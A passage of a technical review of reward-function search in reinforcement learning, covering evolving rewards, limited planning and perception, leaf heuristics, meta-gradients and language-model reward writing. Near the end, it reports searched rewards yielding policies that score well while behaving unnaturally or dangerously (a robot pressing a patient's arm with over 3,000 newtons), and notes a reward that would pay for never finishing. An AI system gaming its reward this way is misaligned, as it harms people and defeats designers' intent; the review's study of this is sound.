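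The result reversed when the payoffs drifted at every step. The task reward then gave 32,220 and a fixed aspiration level 30,880, whereas an aspiration level that rose by 0.005 per step gave 34,609. The fixed-aspiration agent had a learning rate of 0.1 and the task-reward agent 0.8, which may account for some of the former's deficit. With levers there is no next state, so bootstrapping cannot prolong the optimism. At a learning rate of 0.1, the optimism falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 pulls of a lever. Unlike a fixed level, the rising level renews it, because the amount subtracted from each payoff grows by 1 every 200 steps. Levers the agent has not pulled recently therefore look better, which is useful when any lever may have improved.

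### Revising rewards while the world changes

In all of these experiments, the search ended before the agent's life began. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), a simulated population instead revised its rewards while the simulation ran. Creatures that survived and reproduced passed on their rewards, without an explicit fitness function to score them.

The creatures ate plants, mated and collected objects, and all of them learned through one shared neural network. Their reward was a weighted sum of seven terms, including food, offspring, pain and coins. Each child inherited its mother's reward weights and the amount of each kind of reward to expect by a given age. A mother passed on a higher weight and expectation for any kind of reward she had collected more of than expected, and lower ones for any she had collected less of. Only the weight for pain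 stayed fixed. This inheritance encouraged children to behave as their mothers had, and mothers whose behaviour helped them survive tended to have more children.

Coins were useless, and collecting them cost time and energy, but the initial reward paid 0.3 for each one. Bailey then increased the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. At constant rates of 50 or more, populations without learning always died out. With the rising supply, the survival rates were:

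| Population | Slower increase | Faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, fixed reward | 0% | 0% |
| Learning, fixed reward | 0% | 0% |
| Learning and genetic evolution, fixed reward | 0% | 0% |
| Learning, revised reward | 80% | 83% |
| Learning and genetic evolution, revised reward | 75% | 0% |

These figures come from 10 or 12 runs each. In the surviving populations that learned and revised their rewards, the reward weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. Learning helped populations with a fixed reward survive longer, but they still died out because they kept learning to collect more coins.

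This isn't evidence that a searched reward beats a task reward, because the losing reward gave credit for a useless activity. The comparison lacks a fixed reward that gives no credit for coins, which might well have been enough. In another experiment, Bailey gave populations an initial coin weight of only 0.001, and they largely ignored coins as the supply grew, although they could have revised that weight.

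The experiment shows that a population can respond to novel change by revising its rewards. Bailey also introduced "vitamins", objects that added energy and made reproduction more likely, to populations that had never encountered them. The weight for collecting them rose from 0.001 to the maximum of 1. But revision takes generations, and a population may die out first. When the introduced objects were mildly poisonous and their supply grew slowly, 75% of populations survived, while none survived when the poison was stronger and its supply grew faster. The method also can't add a term for something the original reward function left out.

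### Change without warning

Bailey's populations faced a change that was not in their initial training, but Singh, Zheng, Dubey, Petrowski and their colleagues all tested their searched rewards on the same schedule of change used in the search. A reward may do well in such a test because it helps agents respond to change in general, or because it suits that schedule.

Other recent research on changing environments has mostly adapted different parts of the agent:

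- *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies gradual change driven by a hidden variable, such as a noisy wave that brings old conditions back.
- *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) has agents detect changes in the reward or the available actions and adjust to them.
- *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) concerns large, unexpected changes.

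Run and Ding argue that neither a high average score nor success on new but unchanging tasks proves that an agent adapts to change. They recommend measuring how quickly agents recover after each change, while varying how often changes happen and how visible they are. In the world with moving food, an experimenter could run the search with the food moving every 1,250 steps, then test the winning reward with moves after 700 steps in some lives and 2,000 in others. A reward that encourages exploration after any worse-than-expected result should still help. A reward tied to the 1,250-step schedule would make the agent less decisive when no move was coming and leave it unprepared for the moves that did happen.

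## Can a reward make up for an agent's limited planning or perception?

A short life and a changing world both leave an agent with too little up-to-date experience, but some agents fall short however much experience they get. An agent that plans three steps ahead will keep missing food that is ten steps away, and one that can't see the food won't learn to walk straight to it, even in a world that never changes. Such limits aren't among Niekum and colleagues' three classes of problem, but they may be the most general condition under which a searched reward helps, because any agent in a world too large to model exactly has some. Sorg counts even slow learning as one of these limits, since an agent with unlimited computing power could use the best possible learning method.

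### A worm the agent cannot see

Singh and colleagues tested a limit on perception in a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the corridors connect only on the left. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The agent observes where it is, whether it is hungry, and whether its square contains a worm. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

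This agent counts how often each action in each situation led to each outcome, treats these frequencies as a model of the world, and at every step computes the best policy for that model. Because it does this instead of Q-learning, starting values don't matter, and every version of the task reward produces the same behaviour.

The weakness is that the model treats the current observation as the full state. The observation doesn't show which corridors the agent has searched since its last meal. This information would be useful because the worm cannot be in those corridors.

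The candidate rewards combined eating with a *recency* term:

r = w₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. A positive w₂ rewards it for doing what it has not done lately, much like the term in Guo and colleagues' maze. These are the averages over 200 lives:

| Reward | w₁ | w₂ | Worms eaten |
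|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best searched reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The task reward does so badly because the agent gets stuck after its first meal. Before that meal, the model predicts no reward anywhere, so all actions have equal value and the agent wanders. Suppose it then finds a worm at the end of the top corridor. The model now assigns some probability to finding a worm on entering that square, and none to finding one at the other two ends. The agent steps out of the square and back in. Each failure lowers the estimated probability, perhaps from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, but it stays above the zero estimated for the other ends. The agent therefore keeps returning to the same square, even though no worm can appear there until it has eaten one somewhere else.

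A longer life hardly helps the agent when it uses the task reward. Sorg and colleagues ran the same agent for 200,000 steps, and with the task reward it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in the whole run. With the best searched reward, it ate about 14,900 over the same number of steps.

Potential-based shaping would not help the agent either, because it also preserves the optimal policies of the agent's mistaken model. The agent follows the best policy for that model exactly, so it would keep visiting the same square.

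### Was exploration all that was missing?

An agent that always follows its model explores only by breaking ties at random. The Q-learning agents in the earlier experiments sometimes took random actions, which would eventually have got this agent out of the corridor. The difference between 1.086 and 408.70 worms may therefore show only that the agent needed more exploration, which a designer could have added without changing the reward.

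The random agent explores all the time and never gets stuck, but the agent with the best searched reward ate almost seven times as many worms. It did better because it explored systematically, trying each corridor in turn instead of going back into one it had just left.

Even so, sevenfold overstates the benefit of being systematic. The random agent chooses among five actions, so it often walks away from a worm it has found. On this grid, an agent that moved at random but always ate a worm when it reached one would need about 97 steps per worm, or 103 worms in a lifetime. The agent with the searched reward eats about four times as many. Singh and colleagues did not test an agent that combined the task reward with a tuned amount of random action, though that test would have answered the objection most directly.

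The recency term encourages exploration, but it also supplies some of the memory the agent lacks, because it depends on a record of what the agent has done that the agent's own state doesn't contain. Sorg and colleagues compared the limited agent with one that keeps track of which corridors might still hold the worm and plans accordingly. With only the task reward, that agent ate 0.1153 worms per step over 200,000 steps, against 0.0745 for the limited agent with the searched reward and 0.0060 for random action. Its performance is optimal here, since checking the two remaining corridors in the best order takes 8.67 steps per worm on average, or 0.115 worms per step.

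With the searched reward, the limited agent reached about 65% of the best possible rate. A designer who has enough computation for the better memory should use it. But in larger worlds, tracking everything that might be true can require far more computation, while adding a recency term takes little.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan. From the worst position, the agent has to plan eight steps ahead to reach the worm and eat it. If the worm is beyond its planning range, the agent finds no reward in any direction, so with the task reward it moves at random until it happens to come within range. The recency term makes it search instead.

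The best reward weights were searched for separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, and performance was then measured over 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the agent does no planning, and no reward can help it. At depths of 8 and above, the task reward was already optimal, so the searched reward added nothing. At the depths in between, the searched reward gave a large gain, and in some cases it let an agent match or beat one that used the task reward and planned two steps further. Because the test was so long, faster learning is unlikely to explain the gain.

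A shallow planner may also choose a nearby option over a better one farther away. In a slightly larger grid, Bratman and colleagues put an endless supply of food worth 0.01 at the end of every corridor and a single item worth 1 at the end of one of them. With the task reward, agents needed to plan 11 steps ahead to act optimally. Whether a designer should use deeper planning or a search over rewards depends on the resources each requires, which the next section discusses.

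A simplified driving example shows how the best reward depends on planning depth. A car is stuck behind a slower one with 15 steps of its journey left. Each step behind the slow car carries a penalty of 1. Changing lanes carries a one-time penalty of 8, after which the road is clear. Changing lanes immediately therefore gives a total penalty of 8, compared with 15 for staying. But suppose the car plans only five steps ahead. Over those steps, staying gives a penalty of only 5, so the car stays. It replans after every step with the same result, and its total penalty reaches 15.

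The designer can correct this by increasing the penalty for driving slowly. If the car plans K steps ahead, it changes lanes when K times the penalty exceeds 8:

| Steps planned ahead | Apparent cost of staying under the task penalty | Penalty per slow step that makes the car change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | More than 4 |
| 5 | 5 | More than 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | More than 1 |
| 10 | 10 | The task penalty of 1 is enough |

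The fewer steps ahead a car plans, the more its penalty has to be exaggerated. The exaggerated penalty can then lead to the wrong choice near the end of the journey. With only six steps left, the true penalty would be 6 for staying and 8 for changing lanes, but a car that plans five steps ahead with a penalty of 1.7 would still change lanes.

Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, found much the same in a driving simulator. Their car planned 5 steps ahead on a 15-step journey, and when it planned with the true cost, it slowed down behind another car. They searched over cost functions, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and scored each one by the true cost of the resulting drive. The best cost function penalised the car for staying in the centre of its lane, although the task didn't favour any lane. With this function the car overtook,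 and the true cost fell by 86%. That figure is for the starting position used in the search, but the function also did better than the true cost from 24 new starting positions.

In another of their scenarios, the planner had a less obvious limit. A slow car ahead was about to move into one of two lanes, and the planner could not take into account that it would soon find out which, so it braked and picked a lane arbitrarily. The searched cost reduced the penalty for driving on the line and increased the penalty for driving slowly. With this cost, the planner's car kept its speed, waited for the other driver to choose, and took the free lane, which reduced the true cost by 49%. The searched cost was more fragile in this scenario. When Jain and colleagues selected it using fewer than five starting positions, it often did worse than the true cost from new positions.

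### A reward or a value at the horizon?

Chess programmers have long had another remedy for shallow planning. The program looks a few moves ahead and adds an estimate of how good the final position is. Claude Shannon described this in 1950. The final positions are the leaves of the tree of possible futures, so the estimate is called a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*. If the planner looks H steps ahead and L(s) is the value it places on leaf state s, it scores a plan as

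r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴL(s_H)

In the driving example, the correct leaf value after five steps is 0 for a car that has changed lanes. For a car still in the slow lane it is −8, because changing lanes then would lose less reward than staying for the last ten steps. Staying for the first five steps therefore loses 5 + 8 = 13 and changing at once loses 8, so the car changes lanes with its original reward function.

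Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, asked whether a searched reward can do anything that a leaf value can't. They first proved that leaf values amount to potential-based shaping. If the potential is L, the shaping rewards along an H-step plan sum to γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀). The first term is the leaf value, and the second is the same for every plan from the current state. Because a shallow planner stops at step H, the first term doesn't vanish and can change what the agent does.

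A general reward can do more than a leaf value because it can depend on the route. Suppose two plans start and end in the same states and take the same number of steps, but one passes a cliff edge and the other a meadow. A leaf value adds the same amount to both plans, while a general reward can favour the one that passes the meadow.

This extra freedom is useless if the short horizon is the agent's only limit. An otherwise exact planner makes perfect decisions when it has the true optimal value at each leaf, and no reward can improve on that. The sceptic who said the agent in the corridor needed hints rather than a new goal is also right about this kind of planner. But the designer rarely knows the true values. Jain and colleagues tried a learned leaf value in their overtaking scenario, and it reduced the true cost by 60%. Combining it with the searched cost reduced the true cost by 80%.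 They call the two methods complementary, but the searched cost had achieved 86% without a leaf value, so the combination clearly improved only on the leaf value.

A general reward can help more when the planner also makes mistakes before it reaches the leaves. Many planners sample a few possible outcomes of each action rather than considering them all. Suppose a state offers two actions, each with an even chance of yielding 1 or 0, and the planner samples two outcomes of each. Both actions are worth 0.5. But the planner takes the higher of its two estimates, which averages 0.69, so it overestimates the state's value. Such errors occur at every level of the tree and accumulate with depth, and a correction at the leaves can't target them.

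Sorg and colleagues tested two planners of this sort in small mazes with pits that sent the agent back to the start. Agents with searched rewards behaved almost optimally at every planning depth tested. Agents using leaf values did worse, and deeper planning made the leaf values less effective. Even with the true optimal values at the leaves, one planner did better looking one step ahead than three.

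Two features of this test favoured the reward. The general reward had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, and the agent adjusted these numbers by a gradient method while it acted in a single maze. The reward could therefore have come to mark the right path, like the reward that contained the answer on the six-by-six grid. The gradient method also seems to have been poor at finding leaf values. In one of the tests, its leaf values did worse than those from an ordinary value-learning method, so they can't have been the best available. The proof that rewards can express more than leaf values is sound, but the size of the gap in the mazes is less reliable.

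### When the agent's model is wrong

However far ahead an agent looks, it can still plan badly if its model can't represent how its world works. Sorg and colleagues built two worlds where this happens. In one, the worm alternates between the two corners on the right, and the shortest path between them runs through a dark room of two squares that the agent can't tell apart. With the task reward, the agent repeatedly enters the room and comes out on the side it entered, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the other world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent keeps trying to push through because its model can't represent that the wind depends on where the worm is.

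The candidate rewards had a term for the model's recent prediction errors and a term for actions the agent had rarely tried. The error term averages each prediction's errors over time before squaring them. Errors due to pure chance tend to cancel out, so the term is large only where the model is wrong in a consistent way. In both worlds, the best reward penalised these errors heavily, with weights of −0.963 and −0.975, and gave a small bonus for novelty. Without that bonus the agent might never have built a model at all, since every model is poor at first. The agent learned to take the long way round:

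| Worms per 1,000 steps | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Task reward | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best searched reward | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Best possible while avoiding the difficult squares | 90.3 | 82.6 |

A theorem from control engineering explains why a penalty can stand in for a better model. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a planner that sees the full state but has the wrong model, and that has the true optimal values V* at its leaves. They prove that, under mild conditions, it acts optimally in the real world if its reward for each step is changed. In the notation used here, the new reward is

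r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(𝔼_real[V*(s′)] − 𝔼_model[V*(s′)])

The term in brackets is the next state's true expected value minus the value the model predicts. When the planner adds its prediction γ𝔼_model[V*(s′)] to this reward, the model's error cancels, leaving the action's true value. If the model is right, the bracket is zero and the task reward needs no correction. If the model overestimates an action's value, the correction is a penalty. The penalty on prediction errors in the dark room is a cruder correction because it discourages the agent from going wherever the model is wrong, even where the model underestimates the value.

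The theorem doesn't give a practical way to calculate the changed reward, because anyone who could calculate the bracket would already know the optimal values and would not need the planner. Gros and Zanon therefore propose learning the changed reward from data. The theorem also doesn't cover the hidden worm, because it assumes that the agent observes the full state.

### Lifting the limits

If these gains come from the agents' limits, they should disappear when the limits are removed. Sorg and colleagues tested this directly only in the planning-depth experiment, where they repeated the search at each depth, and the gain did disappear. For the hidden worm, they gave an agent with full memory the task reward but did not search for a better one. No better reward was possible, because that agent was already optimal. For the dark room and the fan, they did not build an agent with an adequate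 model.

Their last experiment used the acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint and has to swing its tip above a line, using only a motor at its elbow. The agent learned by Q-learning. The arm has too many possible positions and speeds for a table, so the agent grouped similar ones together, and Sorg and colleagues varied how fine the grouping was. Fitness was higher the fewer steps the agent needed to complete 50 episodes, and the task reward was −1 per step. The best searched reward was about h − 0.1 at every resolution, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 to 1. It helped at all but the coarsest resolution. Finer grouping did not remove the gain, which seems at first to contradict the prediction.

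However, this agent had another limit besides the coarse grouping that the experimenters varied. It had to learn from scratch, and its steps while learning counted against it. The task reward gives no feedback on progress until the tip crosses the line, whereas a reward for height gives feedback on every swing. A finer view of the arm does not supply that feedback, so the height reward could still help an agent without coarse grouping.

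The height reward also relies on the agent's limited control. The line is at a height of 0.5 and the reward is positive above 0.1, so an agent that could hold the tip just below the line would collect more reward by never finishing.

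## How are reward functions searched, and what does the search cost?

Most of the gains described so far came from searches whose cost the experimenters left out of the comparison. Scoring a candidate reward normally takes at least one training run, so testing thousands of candidates takes thousands of runs. Later methods need fewer runs because they get more information from each one or make better guesses about what to try next. Each of them also needs something that simple trial does not:

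| Method | What it varies | What drives the search | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | A few numbers, each from a fixed list | The fitness of each candidate | Only the ability to run agents |
| Genetic programming | Small programs | Fitness, which decides the programs to breed from | Many generations of agents |
| Gradient through a planner | Weights on chosen features | Task reward as it arrives during one life | A planner that can calculate how its choices depend on the reward |
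| Meta-gradient through learning | A table or neural network | Task reward over many lives | Access to the agent's learning rule |
| Language-model search | Program code | Scores and training records | A capable language model and a description of the task |

### Trying everything, or breeding programs

If a reward function has d numbers and each can take m values, there are mᵈ candidates. Three weights with five possible values each give 125 candidates, which is manageable. But if the reward for the animal on the grid had a separate number for each of the 144 states, even two possible values per number would give 2¹⁴⁴ candidates, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

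But enumeration assumes nothing about the agent. It scores each candidate reward function by how well the agent does over its whole lifetime, so it can exploit any of the conditions covered so far. The candidates are independent, so many computers can test them at once.

Genetic programming scores candidates in the same way and can exploit the same conditions, but it doesn't need a complete list of them. It starts with random programs and gives the fittest ones the best chance of producing offspring. Some offspring are copies with random changes, and others combine parts of two parents. The system that Niekum and colleagues used can in principle express any computable function, so the search can change the form of a reward as well as its numbers.

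However, a fitness score doesn't explain why a program failed, and most random changes make a program worse, so the search has to test many programs. For example, evolving 100 programs for 50 generations, with ten lives per program in each generation, takes 50,000 lives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for designing rewards, describes this as the tradeoff for such flexibility.

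### Following the slope of fitness

A small change to a reward alters what the agent learns, which alters its behaviour and so its fitness. If each of these effects can be calculated by a known method, the search can compute which way to adjust all the reward's parameters at once.

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) does this for an agent that learns a table of values by a close relative of Q-learning. The agent's action probabilities vary smoothly with its table entries. If it always took the action with the highest entry, a small change in the reward would usually not affect its choices. After each life, the algorithm works backwards through every step, calculating how each reward affected later table entries, later choices and finally fitness. It then adjusts the reward function, and a new agent starts its life, possibly in another environment.

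In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, the method needed just over 100 lives and took minutes rather than hours to find a reward that did almost as well as the one from the exhaustive search. In the world with boxes of food, 30 lives were enough. Over 30 test environments, agents' totals were 13,833 with the new reward, 13,374 with the best reward from the exhaustive search, and 11,847 with a simple reward based on fitness. The new reward led the exhaustive search's by only about 3%, and its results varied more between environments. The search had tuned it to some arrangements of the boxes at the expense of others, which can raise the average that the search maximises.

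This method has no slope to follow when an agent earns no fitness during its life. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, Dabney and Barto randomly changed the reward whenever this happened. The calculated slopes also tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control over a long life. The search can also stop at a reward that is better than similar rewards but far from the best.

A gradient search doesn't always take the fewest steps. In a small three-room world with a fixed goal, the reward it found matched a shaping reward based on the optimal values. Dabney and Barto count it as an advantage that their method did not need to solve the world first, but finding those optimal values took them a single run of 200,000 steps, while the gradient search took 25 lives. If these lives were as long as the 70,000-step lives used for testing, the search took 1.75 million steps, almost nine times as many.

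### Improving a reward during one life

Changing a planning agent's reward changes its behaviour immediately, because no table of values has to be updated first. Sorg, Singh and Lewis used this in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* to improve an agent's reward while the agent was still using it.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent is eating and how long ago it last visited its current square. With θ as the list of weights, each step goes as follows:

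1. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead with its current weights, which gives each action a a score Q(a).
2. It picks an action at random, with a probability μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)). The larger τ is, the more the agent favours high scores.
3. It calculates how a small increase in each weight would have changed the probability of this choice. It adds the result to z, a fading record of its recent choices: z ← βz + ∇_θ log μ(a)
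4. If a task reward r arrives, it adjusts the weights: θ ← θ + αrz

The third step is practical because the calculation resembles planning. Raising the weight on a feature raises an action's score by the discounted amount of that feature the agent expects along its plan. Suppose the agent expects 2 units of novelty from a plan that starts with a step left and 0.5 from one that starts with a step right. If it is equally likely to choose either, the average is 1.25. Going left then adds τ(2 − 1.25) = 0.75τ to the record for novelty, and going right subtracts 0.75τ. The weight on novelty therefore rises if the agent finds a worm soon after going left and falls if it finds one soon after going right.

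In the world with three corridors and a visible worm, adjusting the reward significantly improved the performance of agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead. As in the earlier planning-depth experiment, agents that could plan far enough to reach any worm gained nothing.

The choice of features affected how fast the search was and how good the reward could become. With a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, agents eventually approached the best possible performance at every planning depth. With a few features based on recency, agents that planned to depths of three to five approached it sooner, but those that planned less deeply levelled off below it. Sorg and colleagues also gave agents a false model of the world with no walls between the corridors. Agents with the full set of weights could overcome this error, but they took more than ten times as long.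 Those that ignored the model and did not plan learned fastest.

This method exploits limits on an agent's planning or model. It works within a single life, so it can't collect knowledge that many environments share, and a short life may end before the weights become useful. The method also requires tuning. Sorg and colleagues tried a range of values for α and six values for β, and reported the best combination for each agent. A designer with an unfamiliar task would have to do this tuning too.

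### Meta-gradients through the policy update

Agents that learn without planning respond to a reward more slowly, through many small updates to their policy. A *meta-gradient* method calculates how the reward affects those updates. Zheng and colleagues used one to train the previously described reward networks with memory.

Let θ be the parameters of the agent's policy π, and η the parameters of the reward network. After an action a in state s, the agent updates its policy by

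θ′ = θ + αG_η ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where G_η is the discounted sum of the network's rewards over the rest of the episode. The update makes the action more likely if that sum is positive. The outer search then changes η in the direction

∇_η J = 𝔼[G_life ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ∇_η θ]

This is the chain rule applied to the agent's learning. The last factor, ∇_η θ, measures how the reward network affects the policy's parameters. The middle factor measures how those parameters affect the probability of the next action. G_life is the task reward the agent collects from then on, including in later episodes.

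A policy with one parameter, θ, shows how the factors combine. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is initially 0.5. The network gives a reward of η for going right, and η also starts at 0. For a step right, the derivative of log π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the update adds 0.1 × 0.5 × η = 0.05η to θ, and ∇_η θ is 0.05. Suppose the agent then goes right again and collects a task reward of 4 over the rest of its life. The formula gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the search raises η, and later agents get more reward for going right. The real method averages this calculation over many steps and lives.

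The method doesn't need a model of the world, because the agents gather experience by acting in it. Following all of the reward's effects through an agent's whole life would require calculating backwards through thousands of policy updates, so Zheng and colleagues truncated the calculation after five. Each update used 4 to 16 steps of experience, depending on the world, so the calculation covered only 20 to 80 steps.

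To include what happens afterwards, they train a second network, the *lifetime value function* V, to predict the task reward that remains in the agent's life. After n observed steps, the prediction takes the place of the rest:

G_life ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

The search can then credit an exploratory step for information that is useful in a later episode. It still doesn't account for the reward's effects on the policy beyond five updates. The sum is also discounted at 0.99 per step, so a gain 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of its value, and the search doesn't quite maximise the lifetime total.

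A more limited 2018 version by Zheng, Oh and Singh adjusted the reward during one agent's life on one task and judged it by the return from a single episode. The 2020 method can exploit variation between environments, the need to explore within a life, and changes that follow a regular pattern.

Training the reward network takes a lot of experience. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the network 200,000 times. In Random ABC, each reward update used five policy updates of four steps each, for a total of 64 × 5 × 4 × 200,000 = 256 million steps. A life there lasts at most 500 steps, so the training took the equivalent of more than 500,000 lives.

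### Rewards written by language models

Instead of adjusting numbers in a fixed formula, a language model can write a reward function as program code. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for a large body of work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes its loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, and writes a batch of reward functions.
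2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy with each one.
3. The search scores the policies on the task and keeps the best reward.
4. The language model receives that reward, its score and a record of how each of its terms developed during training. It then writes a revised batch.

In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for making a robot arm press a button, and a policy was trained on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Genetic programming would have to discover by chance that the hand should first approach the button, whereas a language model can propose this in its first batch. The training record may then show, for example, that a reward term for reaching has stopped improving.

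*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states the problem like this:

R* ∈ arg max_R 𝔼[F(𝒜_M(R))]

Here M is an environment, 𝒜_M is the procedure that trains a policy in it, and F scores that policy. This formulation closely resembles the optimal reward problem, and the same 2009 paper is cited for it. However, it has no distribution of environments, and F scores the trained policy rather than everything the agent did while learning. A reward that speeds up learning therefore gets credit only if it leads to a better policy by the end of the training budget.

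The study behind this formula tested six published methods under the same conditions. All but one trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight candidates. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four collections of tasks, but no other method consistently outperformed the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped. All four were simple changes, such as summarising the feedback for the language model.

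Improvements shrank with more rounds of revision, probably because later rounds mostly adjusted the weights on existing terms. Another test divided a total of 16 candidates into rounds in different ways. The division made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but on the other three, a single round without feedback did worst. Feedback therefore seems most useful on tasks that the first batch doesn't solve.

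A search can also find behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. In two tasks, making a simulated humanoid walk and making it crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the reference score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. People have to check for such results, and a count of training runs doesn't include that work.

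### Stopping poor candidates early

Eureka trains every candidate reward's policy to the end, even if it is obviously failing. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead divides training time among the candidates during the search. The algorithm picks a candidate reward, trains that reward's own policy for about a hundredth of a normal run, measures how well the policy does on the task, and picks again.

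Suppose a designer has 16 candidate reward functions but enough compute for only five full training runs. Training each policy to the end would leave 11 candidates untested. Training a policy on each candidate for 1% of a full run would use 0.16 of a run in total, leaving 4.84 runs for the promising candidates.

A search can pass over the best reward function because it may start slowly. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which candidate to train next. The best rule estimates the total shortfall in performance of each candidate's policy so far, and divides training so that these totals stay roughly equal. A poor candidate builds up a large shortfall within a few turns and then has to wait, while a good one can keep training for much longer.

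The experiments covered six simulated control tasks, including balancing a ball and turning an object in a robot hand. With a budget of 15 full training runs, the method's task score was 56% higher than the score from training each candidate's policy to the end. The paper estimates that the method, on one graphics processor, matched the performance of human-written rewards about as quickly as full training did on eight. With budgets of ten runs or more, it surpassed the human-written rewards on average, even though the learning algorithm's settings had originally been tuned for those rewards.

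Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much their selection rule can lose, but they assume that the best candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as every other candidate's from the start. The proof therefore doesn't cover a reward that starts behind and later overtakes the others, which is the case that makes early stopping risky.

### An agent that runs the search

A search can also save training runs by learning more from failed candidates. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined a search that follows a fixed rule for choosing which earlier rewards to show the language model. Across seven tasks for a pair of robot hands, the search tested 684 candidates. About 527 of them (77%) used a full training run but neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so the language model got no information about what had gone wrong.

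Some of this waste is unavoidable, since any search must try rewards that turn out to be poor. But a failure can still be informative. If a robot reaches a cup and never lifts it, the recorded values of each reward term may show why.

Li and colleagues gave a language-model agent access to every reward function, score, training curve and error message from the search so far. The agent decides what to read, keeps notes on its conclusions and writes the next batch of reward functions. It can't train policies or change the recorded scores itself. A fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward function and when it starts afresh.

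With 128 candidates per task, the best rewards from this method led to an average success rate of 91.8% on ten robot-hand tasks. The five rival methods averaged between 64.0% and 79.2%, and a reward for success alone led to 1.4%. The method's lead was larger on the task of running a simulated power grid, where feedback is sparse. All the methods ended at nearly the same level on traffic light control, where delays provide feedback at every step. Li and colleagues ran one search per method on each task, all with the same random seed for training, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.

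Every method in the comparison had the same number of candidates, but language-model use differed. The new method used about 177,000 input tokens (pieces of text) and 22,000 output tokens per candidate, while Eureka used about 3,900 and 3,500. Li and colleagues count only candidates because policy training uses the most resources. On the robot-hand tasks, training and testing one candidate took an hour on average, so 128 candidates took about 128 hours, or less if several ran at once. For the simplest traffic network, a candidate took nine minutes, so the language model would have accounted for a larger share of the resources used.

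The agent also has to be capable. A language model without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no improvement, and on most tasks it used the whole budget without finding a useful reward.

### Many environments or one task?

By the definitions used here, most of these language-model systems automate ordinary reward tuning. They fix one task, one learning algorithm and one training budget, then adjust the reward until the trained policy scores well. The starting positions may vary, but the systems don't usually search for a reward that works across different environments.

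Two studies are partial exceptions. For the power grid, Li and colleagues scored each policy on 16 scenarios with different patterns of supply and demand. They call these scenarios held-out, but they also used the scores to choose between rewards, so the scenarios were held out only from policy training. DrEureka, a later version of Eureka for real robots, has a language model choose a range of physical conditions to train in, but only after the reward search has finished.

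These systems can still benefit from some of the conditions discussed earlier. A fixed training budget acts as a short lifetime, and a reward can compensate for weaknesses in the learning algorithm. The same loop could also benefit from variety or change if the designer scored each reward in several environments or changed the environment during training, but this would take more compute. Training a separate policy in each of ten environments would turn 128 training runs into 1,280.

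All of these tests involve control problems, such as moving robots, managing a power grid or directing traffic. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists its restriction to robotic control as a limitation. The same search could in principle propose rewards for training language models with reinforcement learning. Each candidate would then need a training run of the language model, and results from robots don't show whether the search would find rewards good enough to justify this. The mathematics experiment described earlier is a reason for caution, because its hand-designed reward lost its lead once the comparison included the compute needed to calculate it, and a search would add to that compute.

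### Would the resources do more good elsewhere?

Even if a better reward exists (weak mitigation), the designer might get better results by using the same resources for longer training or deeper planning. Bratman and colleagues therefore tested for strong mitigation, where searching for a reward is the better use of limited resources.

Their agent had two parts. One part, the *critic*, chooses a reward function and judges it by the task reward it leads to. The other, the *actor*, plans with the chosen reward. The ordinary agent has only an actor and plans with the task reward. Let τ now be the computing time allowed for each decision, and let θ be a setting of the planner, such as its depth. Strong mitigation means that

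max_{θ: time with critic ≤ τ} U(actor and critic) > max_{θ: time without critic ≤ τ} U(actor alone)

where U is the average task reward. Each agent gets its best setting that fits the time limit. The critic uses some of that time, so an agent with a critic usually has to plan less deeply.

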